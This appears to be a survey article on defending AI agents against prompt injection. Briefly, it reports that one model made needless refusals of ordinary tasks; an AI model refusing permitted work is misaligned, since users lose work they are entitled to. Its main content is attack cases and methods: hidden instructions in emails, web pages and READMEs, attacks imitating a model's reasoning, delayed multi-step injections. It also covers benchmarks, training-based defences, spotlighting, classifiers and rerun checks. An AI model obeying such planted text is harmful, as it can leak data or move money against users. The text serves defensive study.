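# Prompt-injection defences for AI agents across input channels and threat models

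## How planted instructions reach an AI agent, and who can plant them

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude. The attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them as though they came from the user or the developer. The attack is most dangerous against AI agents. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. It reads outside material as it goes and often uses tools, for example to search a mailbox, open web pages, edit files or make payments. The model only produces text, so a layer of ordinary software, called the harness, feeds it inputs and carries out its tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function such as sending an email.

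The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, abandoned a translation task because the source text contained an instruction to do so. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the term in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that someone other than the user can carry out the attack. Text hidden from the user on a web page could steer the Bing Chat assistant reading that page in the browser's sidebar.

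Prompt injection is direct when the instructions arrive in the user's own turn, and indirect when a third party puts them in something the agent reads while it works. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The candidate can plant that text without access to the recruiter's system.

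Jailbreaking is a different problem from prompt injection, and Willison (2024) objected to people using the terms interchangeably. He defines jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert a model's safety filters, and prompt injection as an attack that depends on an application joining trusted text to untrusted text (reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*). A jailbreaker usually wants something the model should refuse to anyone, but someone injecting a prompt may want an action that is harmless in itself, such as marking an email as read, and is a problem only because the user did not want it. Refusing dangerous requests therefore gives little protection against prompt injection.

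### One stream of text

The developer's instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and every email or web page the agent opens reach the model as one sequence of tokens, or short pieces of text. Developers divide the sequence with role tags that mark each stretch as system, user or tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended ranking, in which system prompts outrank user messages and tool results provide information but not instructions. Nothing in the model enforces that ranking. Ye and colleagues found that models infer who is speaking largely from a passage's style, whatever its tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate was 2% for the injections that the model confused least with a trusted role, judging by its internal state, and 70% for those it confused most.

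Developers have largely fixed a similar weakness in databases. In SQL injection, a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command, so a visitor who types SQL into the name field can get the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer fixes the command's structure in advance and leaves a gap for the input, which the database treats as a value. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works because SQL has a grammar, so a parser can tell code from data. Natural language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

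In 2022, Willison hoped for a model interface with separate inputs for instructions and data, but by April 2023 he thought it would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build one on current architectures. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be completely fixed. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged component that someone without its privileges can trick into acting for them.

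### What agents read, and who can write it

A channel is a route by which material enters the agent. Greshake and colleagues describe several ways an attacker can use one. The attacker can leave text on a public page or in a code repository for an agent to retrieve, email it to the victim, or trick users into pasting it into the agent themselves. A short planted instruction may make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere, and a model that accepts images can pick up instructions from a picture.

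How much an attacker gains from this depends on the agent. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition with 464 participants and 13 models. They placed the attacks where an outsider could plausibly write: the message or review field of a tool result, a comment in a code repository, an advertisement beside a booking form. The table applies the same reasoning to five types of agent.

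| Agent type | What it reads | Who can write there | What it can do | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-transforming (summaries, translations, grades) | Documents, emails, job applications, search results | Applicants, correspondents, authors of any retrieved page | Produce text | A person acts on a false summary or grade |
| Tool-calling | Results returned by tools: messages, calendar entries, bank records, reviews | Anyone who can send a message or fill in a field | Run the functions it has, such as sending mail or paying bills | Stolen data, stolen money |
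| Browser | Live web pages, including webmail and shared documents | Site owners, commenters, correspondents | Click, type and navigate with the user's logins | Almost anything the user could do online |
| Computer-use | Screenshots of a graphical interface | Anyone whose content appears on the screen, advertisers included | Operate programs by mouse and keyboard | False approvals, altered records, actions in any open program |
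| Coding | Source files, comments, configuration files, descriptions of proposed changes | Contributors, authors of imported code | Edit code and run commands | A backdoor in the product, stolen credentials |

Real products mix these types. *LivePI* (2026) lists email, group chat, local files, web pages, responses from other programs and repository contents as possible entry points for a single tool-using agent. Injections through some channels can also affect later tasks. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes a document that corrupts an agent's long-term memory during a routine search and influences an unrelated session weeks later.

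### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker controls, knows, can try and wants, and what counts as success. Narisetty and colleagues observe that people who disagree about whether a defence works are often disagreeing about the threat model, and the published figures support this.

How well a model resists prompt injection can depend on the channel. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but in a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

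Attackers' assumed knowledge of the defence varies just as widely. *AttriGuard* (2026) tests against a "realistic" attacker who knows nothing about the agent or its defence, and against an adaptive attacker who knows both completely and can revise the attack after watching the agent's inputs and outputs. Dziemian and colleagues let participants see the conversation and told them the exact action to provoke, but did not show them the full tool definitions. The researchers say this gave participants more information than real attackers would have, and treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The number of attempts also belongs in the threat model, because an attacker who can keep trying is more dangerous than one who can try only once.

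An attacker may want the agent to do something the user never wanted, which is an attack on integrity, or to leak private data, which is an attack on confidentiality and is called exfiltration. An attacker may also want only a misleading output, such as a flattering summary of a bad product. Tests cover these goals unevenly. *AgentSecBench* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the model reveals a planted secret, outputs a specified token or selects a forbidden action. *CounterSteer* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the agent calls a tool of the attacker's choosing or puts attacker-chosen content in a targeted field of a legitimate call. It records injected text that leaks into other calls but does not score it as compromise. A false summary involves no tool call, so a defence could score perfectly on *CounterSteer* and still leave a summariser exposed.

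Most threat models treat the user's own input as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues do too, but they warn that a user who pastes in text from a hostile page gives the attacker the user's authority.

Studies also differ in what they count as a successful attack. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports both a strict measure, which counts an attack only if the agent completes the attacker's goal with the required details, and a relaxed one, which also counts botched attempts at the harmful action. An agent that tries to pay the attacker but gets the account number wrong is compromised only under the relaxed measure. In most of their scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues also require that the agent's final reply not give the attack away.

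### One sentence in a supplier's email

Suppose a purchasing clerk receives an email from a supplier about an open invoice. The email includes a sentence addressed to any AI assistant handling the mailbox. It states that the clerk has already approved the supplier's new bank account, and it instructs the assistant to confirm the change and pay the invoice to that account. The writer may be the supplier or someone who has broken into the supplier's email.

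A summariser has no tools, so the worst it can do is report the false approval as fact, and no money moves unless a person believes the summary. The clerk will probably notice the error, but a colleague covering for the clerk may not. Greshake and colleagues warned early on that a model's confident tone might lead people to trust it too much when it misreports a document.

The same sentence can do more damage if the assistant can send mail. The assistant can confirm the new account to the finance department from the clerk's own address, which is far more convincing than anything the attacker could send. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested something close to this. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause, which claimed authority for the request in one version and was neutral in the other. When the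 user had authorised only reading tasks, Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model from Meta, still replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the neutral ones. Most of the failure therefore came from the assistant being too ready to act, and the false claim added about four percentage points.

A developer can use the system prompt to forbid the model from following planted instructions. For example, *LLMail-Inject* (2025), an attack challenge set in an email client, uses a system prompt that forbids the model from calling a tool because of anything in a received email. But the model receives this rule as text in the same stream as the email.

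A browser agent logged in to the clerk's accounts could open the bank's site, change the payee and send the payment, with no second person involved who might notice. In a post on hardening its Atlas browser, OpenAI says a successful attack could, for example, make the agent forward a sensitive email, send money or delete cloud files. The Decoder describes an exploit that OpenAI's automated attacker found, in which a planted email instructs the agent to send the user's resignation letter to the chief executive.

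The email is the same in all three cases, but the deployment differs. A deployment is the model together with its harness, tools, permissions and safeguards, as someone uses it for a given job. The clerk's employer cannot work out how much it stands to lose by looking only at a success rate for the model alone.

### Attack success rate, utility and AgentDojo

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, so it depends on what counts as an attack. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. Participants succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, in only 0.5% of attempts, but they did so at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Other tests measure the chance that at least one of several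 attempts succeeds. The Decoder reports a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts on a test by the security firm Gray Swan.

Researchers report utility, which is how well the agent still does the user's task with the defence in place, alongside the attack success rate, because an agent that refused to read anything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter called PIGuard cut the success rate of a standard attack on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro to 0.0%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 89.5% to 54.4%.

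The standard test of both quantities for tool-calling agents is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates four workplaces: an office suite with email and calendar, a Slack messaging workspace, a travel agency and a bank. The agent uses tools to read and change each workplace's state, such as the contents of the inbox or the account balance. A user task might be to count the day's appointments, while an injection task might be to send a security code to the attacker. The test plants the attacker's text in realistic content that the agent will come across during the user's task, such as the body of an email. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same workplace turns 97 user tasks into 629 security cases. *SecOPD* (2026) uses a version with 949 cases, and all the added cases are in the office suite.

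Ordinary code, with no language model as judge, then inspects the agent's output and the state before and after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might hijack a judging model as well. They report three figures:

- benign utility, the share of user tasks the agent solves with no attack present;
- utility under attack, the share of security cases in which it solves the user's task without harmful side effects;
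- targeted attack success rate, the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

Small changes in an attack's wording can greatly affect how often it succeeds. Against GPT-4o, an attack that referred to the model and user in generic terms succeeded in 45.8% of cases. Naming both correctly raised that to 47.7%, and getting either name wrong cut it to about 23%.

AgentDojo is now dated. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that its tasks average only three steps. Debenedetti and colleagues intended researchers to keep adding attacks, but many evaluations, including *SecOPD*'s AgentDojo run, use a fixed attack that comes with the benchmark. *AutoDojo* found that such an attack succeeds less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence, which leaves little room to measure how much a defence helps.

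### Five views on defence

Some researchers want to train the model itself to ignore instructions that arrive in data. Others would screen what the agent reads to catch planted text before the agent acts on it. Those who do not trust the model to refuse use ordinary software outside it to check each action against fixed rules. Designers who expect some attacks to succeed anyway limit what each agent may do, so that a hijacked agent can do little harm. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that an agent has to judge whether an action fits its context, including who is asking and on whose authority, and that looking for instructions is the wrong test.

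## The case for training models to ignore instructions in data

A laboratory has to train its model to ignore instructions in data only once, and every product built on the model gets the protection. The developer of a small email assistant does not have to write security rules or pay for a second model to check what the first one reads. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Meta-SecAlign* for models they trained at Meta and UC Berkeley. These models cost no more to run than the originals, and they resist attacks even in kinds of work that their training did not include. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe in *GPT-Red* how OpenAI took the same approach, hardening GPT-5.6 against prompt injection with the largest safety training run that any laboratory has documented.

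The developer's only remaining job is to pass outside text to the model in the part of the input reserved for it. These methods assume that the developer or the harness knows which text comes from outside.

### The instruction hierarchy and StruQ

OpenAI researchers led by Eric Wallace proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024. They trained a model to rank the system prompt above the user and the user above tool results, and to follow the higher source when two conflict. An instruction in an email arrives as a tool result, so the user's request should override it. OpenAI used the method in GPT-4o mini. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) tested that model in *SecAlign* by having a dummy tool return planted instructions. A simple hand-written attack succeeded 1% of the time, but they could not run stronger attacks that search automatically for effective wording, because OpenAI offers the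 model only through an API.

StruQ appeared earlier in 2024, the first in a line of defences from Sizhe Chen, David Wagner and others at UC Berkeley. It has only two ranks, prompt and data. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, separate them as follows:

- They reserve special tokens as delimiters, to mark where the prompt ends and the data begins.
- A front end deletes anything in the data that could pass for a delimiter, so an attacker cannot close the data section and open a new prompt.
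- They take a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and teach it to follow instructions. Some of the training examples carry an extra instruction in the data, and the correct answer ignores it.

They start from a base model because they blame ordinary instruction training for much of the problem.

The training attacks were all in text that the model had to process, with no tools involved. On Llama and Mistral models, StruQ cut the success rate of hand-written attacks to below 2%. Automated attacks succeeded more often. On Llama, the success rate fell from 97% to 9% for an attack in which another language model writes and revises the injection, but only from 97% to 58% for GCG, which uses the model's own gradients to find an effective string of characters. StruQ caused little or no loss of utility on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares answers to general requests, but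 the SecAlign team later measured a loss of about 4.5 points when they applied StruQ to Llama3-8B-Instruct.

### SecAlign trains on the wrong answer as well

StruQ's training raises the probability of the right answer. Write x for an input that contains a planted instruction, and p for the probability the model gives to an answer. StruQ minimises

−log p(good | x)

Chen and colleagues argue that this is too weak for a language model. A classifier with a handful of categories cannot become surer of one without becoming less sure of the others. A language model can produce so many different texts that raising the probability of one good answer barely lowers the probability of the answer the attacker wants. SecAlign therefore shows the model both answers and trains it to prefer the good one. This is one training pair from the paper, lightly shortened:

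| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Generate a Python function for the provided task |
| Data, with a planted question at the end | Determine whether a number is prime. Do dinosaurs exist? |
| Good answer | Code for a function that tests for primes |
| Bad answer | No, dinosaurs are extinct. |

The planted question in each pair comes from another example in the same public dataset, and the bad answer is that example's correct answer, so nobody has to write attacks or grade answers.

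SecAlign then applies direct preference optimisation, a method that laboratories commonly use to fit models to human preferences. The loss is

−log σ( β [ log( p(good | x) / p₀(good | x) ) − log( p(bad | x) / p₀(bad | x) ) ] )

Here p₀ is the model before this training, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant, which the researchers set to 0.1. The two logarithms measure how much more likely each answer has become since training began, and the loss falls as the good answer's logarithm rises relative to the bad one's. The comparison with p₀ also keeps the model from changing too much and losing its other abilities.

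The team tested SecAlign on 208 text tasks, each with a planted instruction to print a fixed word, and counted an attack as successful if the answer began with that word. No hand-written attacks succeeded. The strongest automated attacks succeeded 1% of the time on a Mistral model and 8% on a Llama model, compared with 27% and 45% under StruQ. AlpacaEval scores did not fall. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) later presented attacks designed to break both defences.

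### Meta SecAlign and the cost in utility

AlpacaEval scores single answers, so it does not measure how SecAlign affects agents' ability to complete tasks. Chen and colleagues applied SecAlign to Llama-3.3-70B and tested the model on AgentDojo's office, banking and travel tasks. The share of tasks the model completed with no attack present fell from 59.8% to 6.2%.

They traced much of the damage to SecAlign's training examples, which always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent's input, the last instruction can be the user's own request. A model trained this way returned an empty reply when asked to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment.

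Meta SecAlign changes SecAlign in two ways. It moves about half of the planted instructions to the beginning of the data. It also replaces the good and bad answers, which an old OpenAI model had written, with answers the model itself generated before training, so that training does not also push it towards another model's style. With both changes, Llama-3.3-70B completed 84.5% of AgentDojo's tasks. That is higher than the undefended model, but the gain is specific to this Llama model, which had often failed to produce a usable tool call or got stuck repeating one. On WASP, a web navigation test, it completed 59.5% of tasks, compared with 62.2% undefended and 45.9% with the original SecAlign. No score on the eight utility tests fell by more than 2.7 points.

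When asked to paraphrase sentences written as commands, Meta SecAlign got 78.9% right and the undefended model 19.8%. In this test, learning to ignore instructions in data did not make the model worse at handling text that contains them, which is a possible side effect of such training.

Others have measured a much larger loss of utility. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) applied Meta SecAlign to two smaller models and tested them on a version of AgentDojo. Benign utility fell from 63.2% to 45.6% on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 72.7% to 45.6% on Llama-3.1-8B. They were comparing a rival's method with their own, but the drops are too large to ignore. Model size does not explain them, since Meta SecAlign's developers found a loss of only one point on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. A developer who applies the recipe to a new model should measure the loss of utility again.

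### Training against an attacker that adapts

StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign train models on attacks generated in advance by a fixed rule. Adversarial training replaces the rule with an automated attacker that searches for attacks that still work on the model.

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) keeps Meta SecAlign's plain text tasks but searches for a strong attack on each one. An attacker language model proposes eight versions of the planted instruction, the model in training responds to them, and a judge model scores how well each version worked. The attacker then uses the scores to propose eight more. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, training uses the best version found.

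They also change the loss. In SecAlign, p₀(good | x) and p₀(bad | x) come from the undefended model as it reads the planted instruction, and the undefended model is easily fooled. Keeping the new model close to it preserves some of the weakness. An ideal model would respond to x as if the planted instruction were absent, and would respond to a clean input exactly as the undefended model does. Its probabilities on x would therefore equal the undefended model's probabilities on the clean version, which the researchers have, because they planted the instruction themselves. Writing c for the clean version, the new loss is

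−log σ( β [ log( p(good | x) / p₀(good | c) ) − log( p(bad | x) / p₀(bad | c) ) ] )

In practice this gives more weight to the examples in which the planted instruction had most changed the undefended model's preference.

The training did not measurably reduce utility. On Qwen3.6-27B, the average over six tests of general ability went from 88.9% to 89.1%, and AgentDojo utility from 89.7% to 90.7%. An adaptive attacker with 800 attempts per task succeeded in 8.8% of AgentDojo cases against the trained model, compared with 78.8% against Meta SecAlign.

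OpenAI also trains the attacker, GPT-Red, which began as a copy of GPT-5.5. GPT-Red can try an attack on a defending model, study the response and revise the attack before submitting it. It earns a reward if the final attack works, and the defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. Wallace and colleagues train GPT-Red against many defenders at once because an attacker facing a single defender tended to rely on one kind of attack.

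The attacks cover far more channels than those in the Berkeley work. GPT-Red plants text in web pages, emails, calendar entries, code files and the results of arbitrary functions. It also generates images, including advertisements inside the screenshots that a computer-use agent receives. It is allowed to alter only one tool result or a few minor files, and not files meant to instruct the agent, such as a user's AGENTS.md.

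GPT-Red found an attack that imitates the model's private reasoning, so that the model treats the attacker's plan as its own. Ye and colleagues describe this as role confusion. In a chat version of the attack, GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had trained on the instruction hierarchy without GPT-Red, resisted 5.2% of attempts, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, but those attacks were written for older models. In a harder test, GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same scenarios and succeeded less than 4% of the time.

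In 2025, Google published an account of defending Gemini against indirect prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues count it among earlier efforts that either prompted an attacker model without training it or trained one on narrow goals.

Heavily defended commercial models can become too cautious. In the *SecPO* tests, Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of AgentDyn's ordinary tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the difference to needless refusals by Claude.

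CoDeL, from Beihang University, addresses a different weakness. The usual benchmark attacks try to make the agent immediately do something unrelated to its task. Yang and colleagues rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks so that the harmful step came several turns later, as part of a plausible workflow. With the attacker's goal and the place of the injection unchanged, the success rate against Meta SecAlign rose from 6.2% to 20.8%.

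CoDeL therefore searches for delayed attacks. Its attacker plants text in tool outputs, choosing the turn, method and wording, and favours successful attacks whose effects take longer to appear. The defender then trains on its failures, and this repeats for ten rounds. At each step, the defender gains 2 points for recognising and refusing an attack and loses 8 if the attack succeeds. It also gains 1.2 for advancing the user's task and loses 2.5 for wasting the step, so it cannot score well by refusing everything.

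On Qwen2.5-7B, CoDeL cut attack success on AgentDojo from 36.4% to 4.2% and raised benign utility from 63.2% to 77.9%. Some of the utility gain may come from practice, because the model trained on AgentDojo tasks. But the reward for progress clearly matters, because utility was only 57.4% without it.

### Does training on one channel protect another?

If a model learns the general rule of not following instructions in the data section, it should apply that rule to any channel the harness puts there. But training rewards whatever separates good answers from bad ones in the examples, which may be a more superficial cue. SecAlign's model learned to rely on position. The rise in success against delayed attacks suggests that Meta SecAlign relies partly on how abruptly an injection changes the subject. Such cues may be missing in another channel or appear in harmless text.

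The *SecPO* paper has the most direct evidence, because it compares attack success rates for two defences on the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, after training on text tasks alone.

| Test | Undefended | Meta SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: tool calls, fixed attack | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDyn: longer tool tasks, fixed attacks | 22.0% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| DTaP: agents in many domains, stronger fixed attacks | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
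| Instructions written on images, to trigger a tool call, 1,600 attempts | 96% | 77% | 0% |
| Instructions written on images, against an OpenClaw agent, 1,600 attempts | 80% | 92% | 0% |

Training on text can evidently protect tool calls and even images, but not reliably. Meta SecAlign was trained on the same kind of text and gave almost no protection on DTaP or for an image-reading agent. The strength of the attacks used in training and the choice of loss function seem to matter more than the input channel. These are one group's results on one model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

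A model that resists injection as an agent may also still be vulnerable in plain-text tasks. Egor Zverev and colleagues built a test called SEP to measure how well models separate instructions from data. It has about 9,000 text tasks, each with a planted instruction and a "witness" word that should appear in the answer only if the model obeyed. Chen and colleagues tried six simple attacks on each task and counted the task as a failure if any of them worked. Undefended Llama-3.3-70B failed on 99.7% of the tasks, and Meta SecAlign on 4.0%. GPT-5 failed on 52.6%, although its attack success rate on the agent benchmark AgentDojo was 0.2%. Gemini 3 Pro failed on 74.6%, compared with an attack success rate of 2.3% on AgentDojo.

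One possible reason is that many of SEP's planted instructions are harmless, so a commercial model may not refuse them. A company that uses such a model to summarise or grade documents still cannot rely on the model's record as an agent. The witness words are also an imperfect measure, because a program that only searches for the letters will find "cat" inside "indicate". *SecPO* reports 67 such false alarms in 1,024 answers.

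To test whether training protects a model on unfamiliar tasks, OpenAI kept all coding-agent tasks out of GPT-5.6's training against GPT-Red, along with one dataset from each of the other domains. Across tests on this and other held-back material, including the strongest half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Grading errors account for some of the failures, but the protection is still clearly weaker on material left out of training, which is a reason to train on many channels.

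Other claims of generalisation rest on narrow tests. Meta SecAlign cut the share of WASP cases in which a web agent was diverted from its task from 20.2% to 1.2%, but the agent read each page as structured text rather than a screenshot. CoDeL resisted three sets of unfamiliar attacks better than its rivals did, but all three sets build on AgentDojo, so they test new attacks in a familiar channel.

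Chen and colleagues examined 140 attacks on DTaP that still beat SecPO and found that the planted text often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's own task. In one case, a user asked the agent to repair a Python environment, and the project's README said that the tests would pass only if the agent also wrote and ran a helper program with weak cryptography. The agent made the repair and also wrote and ran the program. In 75 of the 140 cases, the agent completed the user's task as well as the attacker's, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

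An attacker may not need to give an instruction. A false bug report can lead an agent to decide to install the attacker's package. The supplier's email to the purchasing clerk works partly this way, because it states that the clerk has already approved the new bank account. A model that ignored the email's order to pay might still treat that statement as true. The clerk may well have asked the model to pay the invoice, so it could send the money to that account.

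## The case for screening what the agent reads

A company that rents a model through an API usually cannot retrain it, but it can put a separate component between the model and the outside world. The component marks outside text, deletes planted instructions or blocks a page before the agent acts on it. The company can update the component when attackers change their wording, without waiting for a new model. It can also use a different component for each channel. BrowseSafe, for example, is a detector for browser agents.

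The best evidence for screening is that models seem better at spotting planted instructions than at resisting them. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 on both tasks using AgentDojo. When GPT-4.1 was the agent, at least one of four standard attacks succeeded in 54.5% of cases. When it only checked tool results for planted instructions, it missed 0.13% of the contaminated ones.

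### Marking outside text

The simplest methods leave the text in place and show the model where it came from. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three ways to do this, each with a system prompt that tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text:

- Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text.
- Datamarking puts a special character between the words, so "pay the invoice" becomes "pay^the^invoice".
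- Encoding converts the whole text into a code such as base64, which a capable model can read.

The Microsoft team tested these three defences on 1,000 documents, each with a planted instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents without a defence, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time. Delimiters halved that rate, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to 0.0%. But GPT-3.5-Turbo often misread encoded text, so the team recommends encoding only for the most capable models.

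"Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting" advises against delimiters, because an attacker who learns the symbol can close the marked section early. Datamarking that replaces spaces with a marker can be evaded by writing without spaces. The paper recommends picking a new marker at random for each request and inserting it at random points. If the marker has k characters drawn from a set of N, an attacker has a 1 in Nᵏ chance of guessing it. When the defence encodes the text instead, the choice of code matters. ROT13, for example, replaces each letter with the one 13 places along, so an attacker can submit text that is already shifted, and the defence will turn it back into a readable instruction.

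Later tests support the advice on delimiters. Shi and colleagues found that delimiters cut attack success against GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo only from 54.5% to 51.5%. Google tried a version of spotlighting for Gemini that inserts a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attack's trigger phrases, and would probably work poorly in some languages. This suggests that the markers help more by disrupting the attack's text than by helping the model recognise which text to trust.

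### Classifiers, and what an alarm means

A trained classifier reads a passage and scores how likely it is to be an attack. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes Prompt Guard 2, a classifier Meta uses as part of a larger set of safeguards. If the classifier flags a web page, the harness drops the page before the agent reads it. The larger version has 86 million parameters, far fewer than the models that run agents, and takes 92 milliseconds to check 512 tokens on a data-centre GPU. On a private English test of jailbreak attempts, it caught 97.5% of attacks while flagging 1% of harmless prompts. A smaller version takes 19 milliseconds and caught 88.7%.

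Prompt Guard 2 looks only for explicit techniques, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, because these follow regular patterns, but attackers can avoid these techniques. *AttriGuard* tested Prompt Guard on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using an attack that posed as a message from the user. Prompt Guard reduced the attack's success rate from 33.0% to only 19.8%.

Hostile pages are rare, so even a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 page in 10,000 is hostile, and a filter catches 95% of hostile pages and flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million pages, it catches 95 of the 100 hostile ones and also flags 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms are real. Catching all 100 hostile pages would hardly change that proportion. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000.

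Such a filter is therefore poorly suited to warning users, because a user who sees about a hundred false warnings for every real one will probably start dismissing them all. Blocking does not depend on the user's attention, but it can deprive the agent of pages it needs. An agent that reads 50 harmless pages for one job would lose at least one of them about 40% of the time. Blocking suits channels where hostile text is common or a lost page is easy to replace. Elsewhere, it is better for an alarm to trigger a response that does little harm if the alarm is false, such as deleting the suspicious passage or running a slower check.

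False alarms also build up over a task. Shi and colleagues found that a popular classifier from Protect AI, based on the small language model DeBERTa, flagged 28.4% of clean tool results on AgentDojo. In *MELON*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) counted whole tasks and found false alarms in 61.9% of them. The two figures are compatible, because a task with three tool results, each with an independent 28.4% chance of a false alarm, has about a 63% chance of at least one.

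### Removing planted text, or keeping only what the task needs

PromptArmor uses an ordinary language model as the guard, which checks each tool result for planted instructions. When the guard finds one, it quotes the passage, and a short program deletes the matching text, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation. The agent can then continue the user's task. With GPT-4.1 as both agent and guard, none of the four standard attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 72.0% of the users' tasks under attack, compared with 64.3% without the defence.

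The guard wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean results, and GPT-4o in the same role wrongly flagged 0.07%. If 1 result in 10,000 were hostile, about 1 in 8 of GPT-4o's alarms would be real. That is still too few for warnings, but a mistaken deletion usually does less harm than a blocked page.

The method needs a capable guard model. GPT-3.5 missed 60.2% of contaminated results at first, and 15.7% after Shi and colleagues added a definition of prompt injection to its instructions. The smallest model they tried (0.6 billion parameters) wrongly flagged 62.6% of clean results. When they let it reason first, it missed 75.7% of contaminated ones. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family made almost no errors of either kind.

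Researchers disagree about how far these results extend to unfamiliar attacks. *AttriGuard* suggests that recent models do well because they met the standard attack templates in training. Shi and colleagues had checked whether GPT-4.1 could complete AgentDojo's data from memory, and found signs of memorisation in only 3.5% of samples. But a model can be familiar with a style of attack without having memorised the benchmark. One passage that got past PromptArmor in *AttriGuard*'s tests described a company audit procedure and contained no order to ignore anything. Under the procedure, someone had to send all Slack messages to an outside address after a new colleague joined.

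*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a defence that works without recognising attacks. Before each tool call, a model specifies what data the agent needs, its format and what values make sense. It then extracts only that data from the result. For example, an agent that needs a colleague's email address may receive a whole contact record, including a comments field where an attacker can write. A paragraph planted there does not get through because it is not a valid email address.

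This does not work when the agent needs free text, such as the body of an email to summarise. For that case, the researchers add a second module that shows the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the module removes the words that prompted the call.

With both modules, the average attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 10.3% to 0.1% for Qwen3-32B, but ordinary task completion also fell, from 83.5% to 45.4%. The second module often misclassified normal data as a trigger and deleted information that the agent needed. Parsing alone gave a better trade-off between security and task completion. When the parser could see the whole conversation, attacks succeeded 0.7% of the time and the agent completed 72.2% of ordinary tasks.

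### Did the user's request cause this action?

Other defences act only after the agent proposes an action, usually a tool call. To test whether the user's request or the outside material caused the action, they rerun the agent with one of the two changed.

MELON reruns the agent with the user's task replaced by a neutral one, such as summarising the material and carrying out any instructions in it. If the agent proposes much the same tool call without seeing the user's task, the material must have prompted it, and MELON stops the task. MELON also stores the calls from earlier reruns to catch instructions that the agent follows a few steps late. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, it cut average attack success from 16.1% to 0.2%, but also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 80.4% to 68.0%. It roughly doubles API costs.

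MELON's title calls it a provable defence. The proof concerns a version that averages n reruns, each with a different neutral task. If harmless actions have an average similarity score of μ, and the alarm threshold is θ, the probability of a false alarm is at most

exp(−2n(θ − μ)²)

With μ = 0.3, θ = 0.5 and 100 reruns, the bound is about 0.03%, and a similar formula covers missed attacks. But it holds only if the reruns err independently, which is doubtful when the same model reads the same planted text every time.

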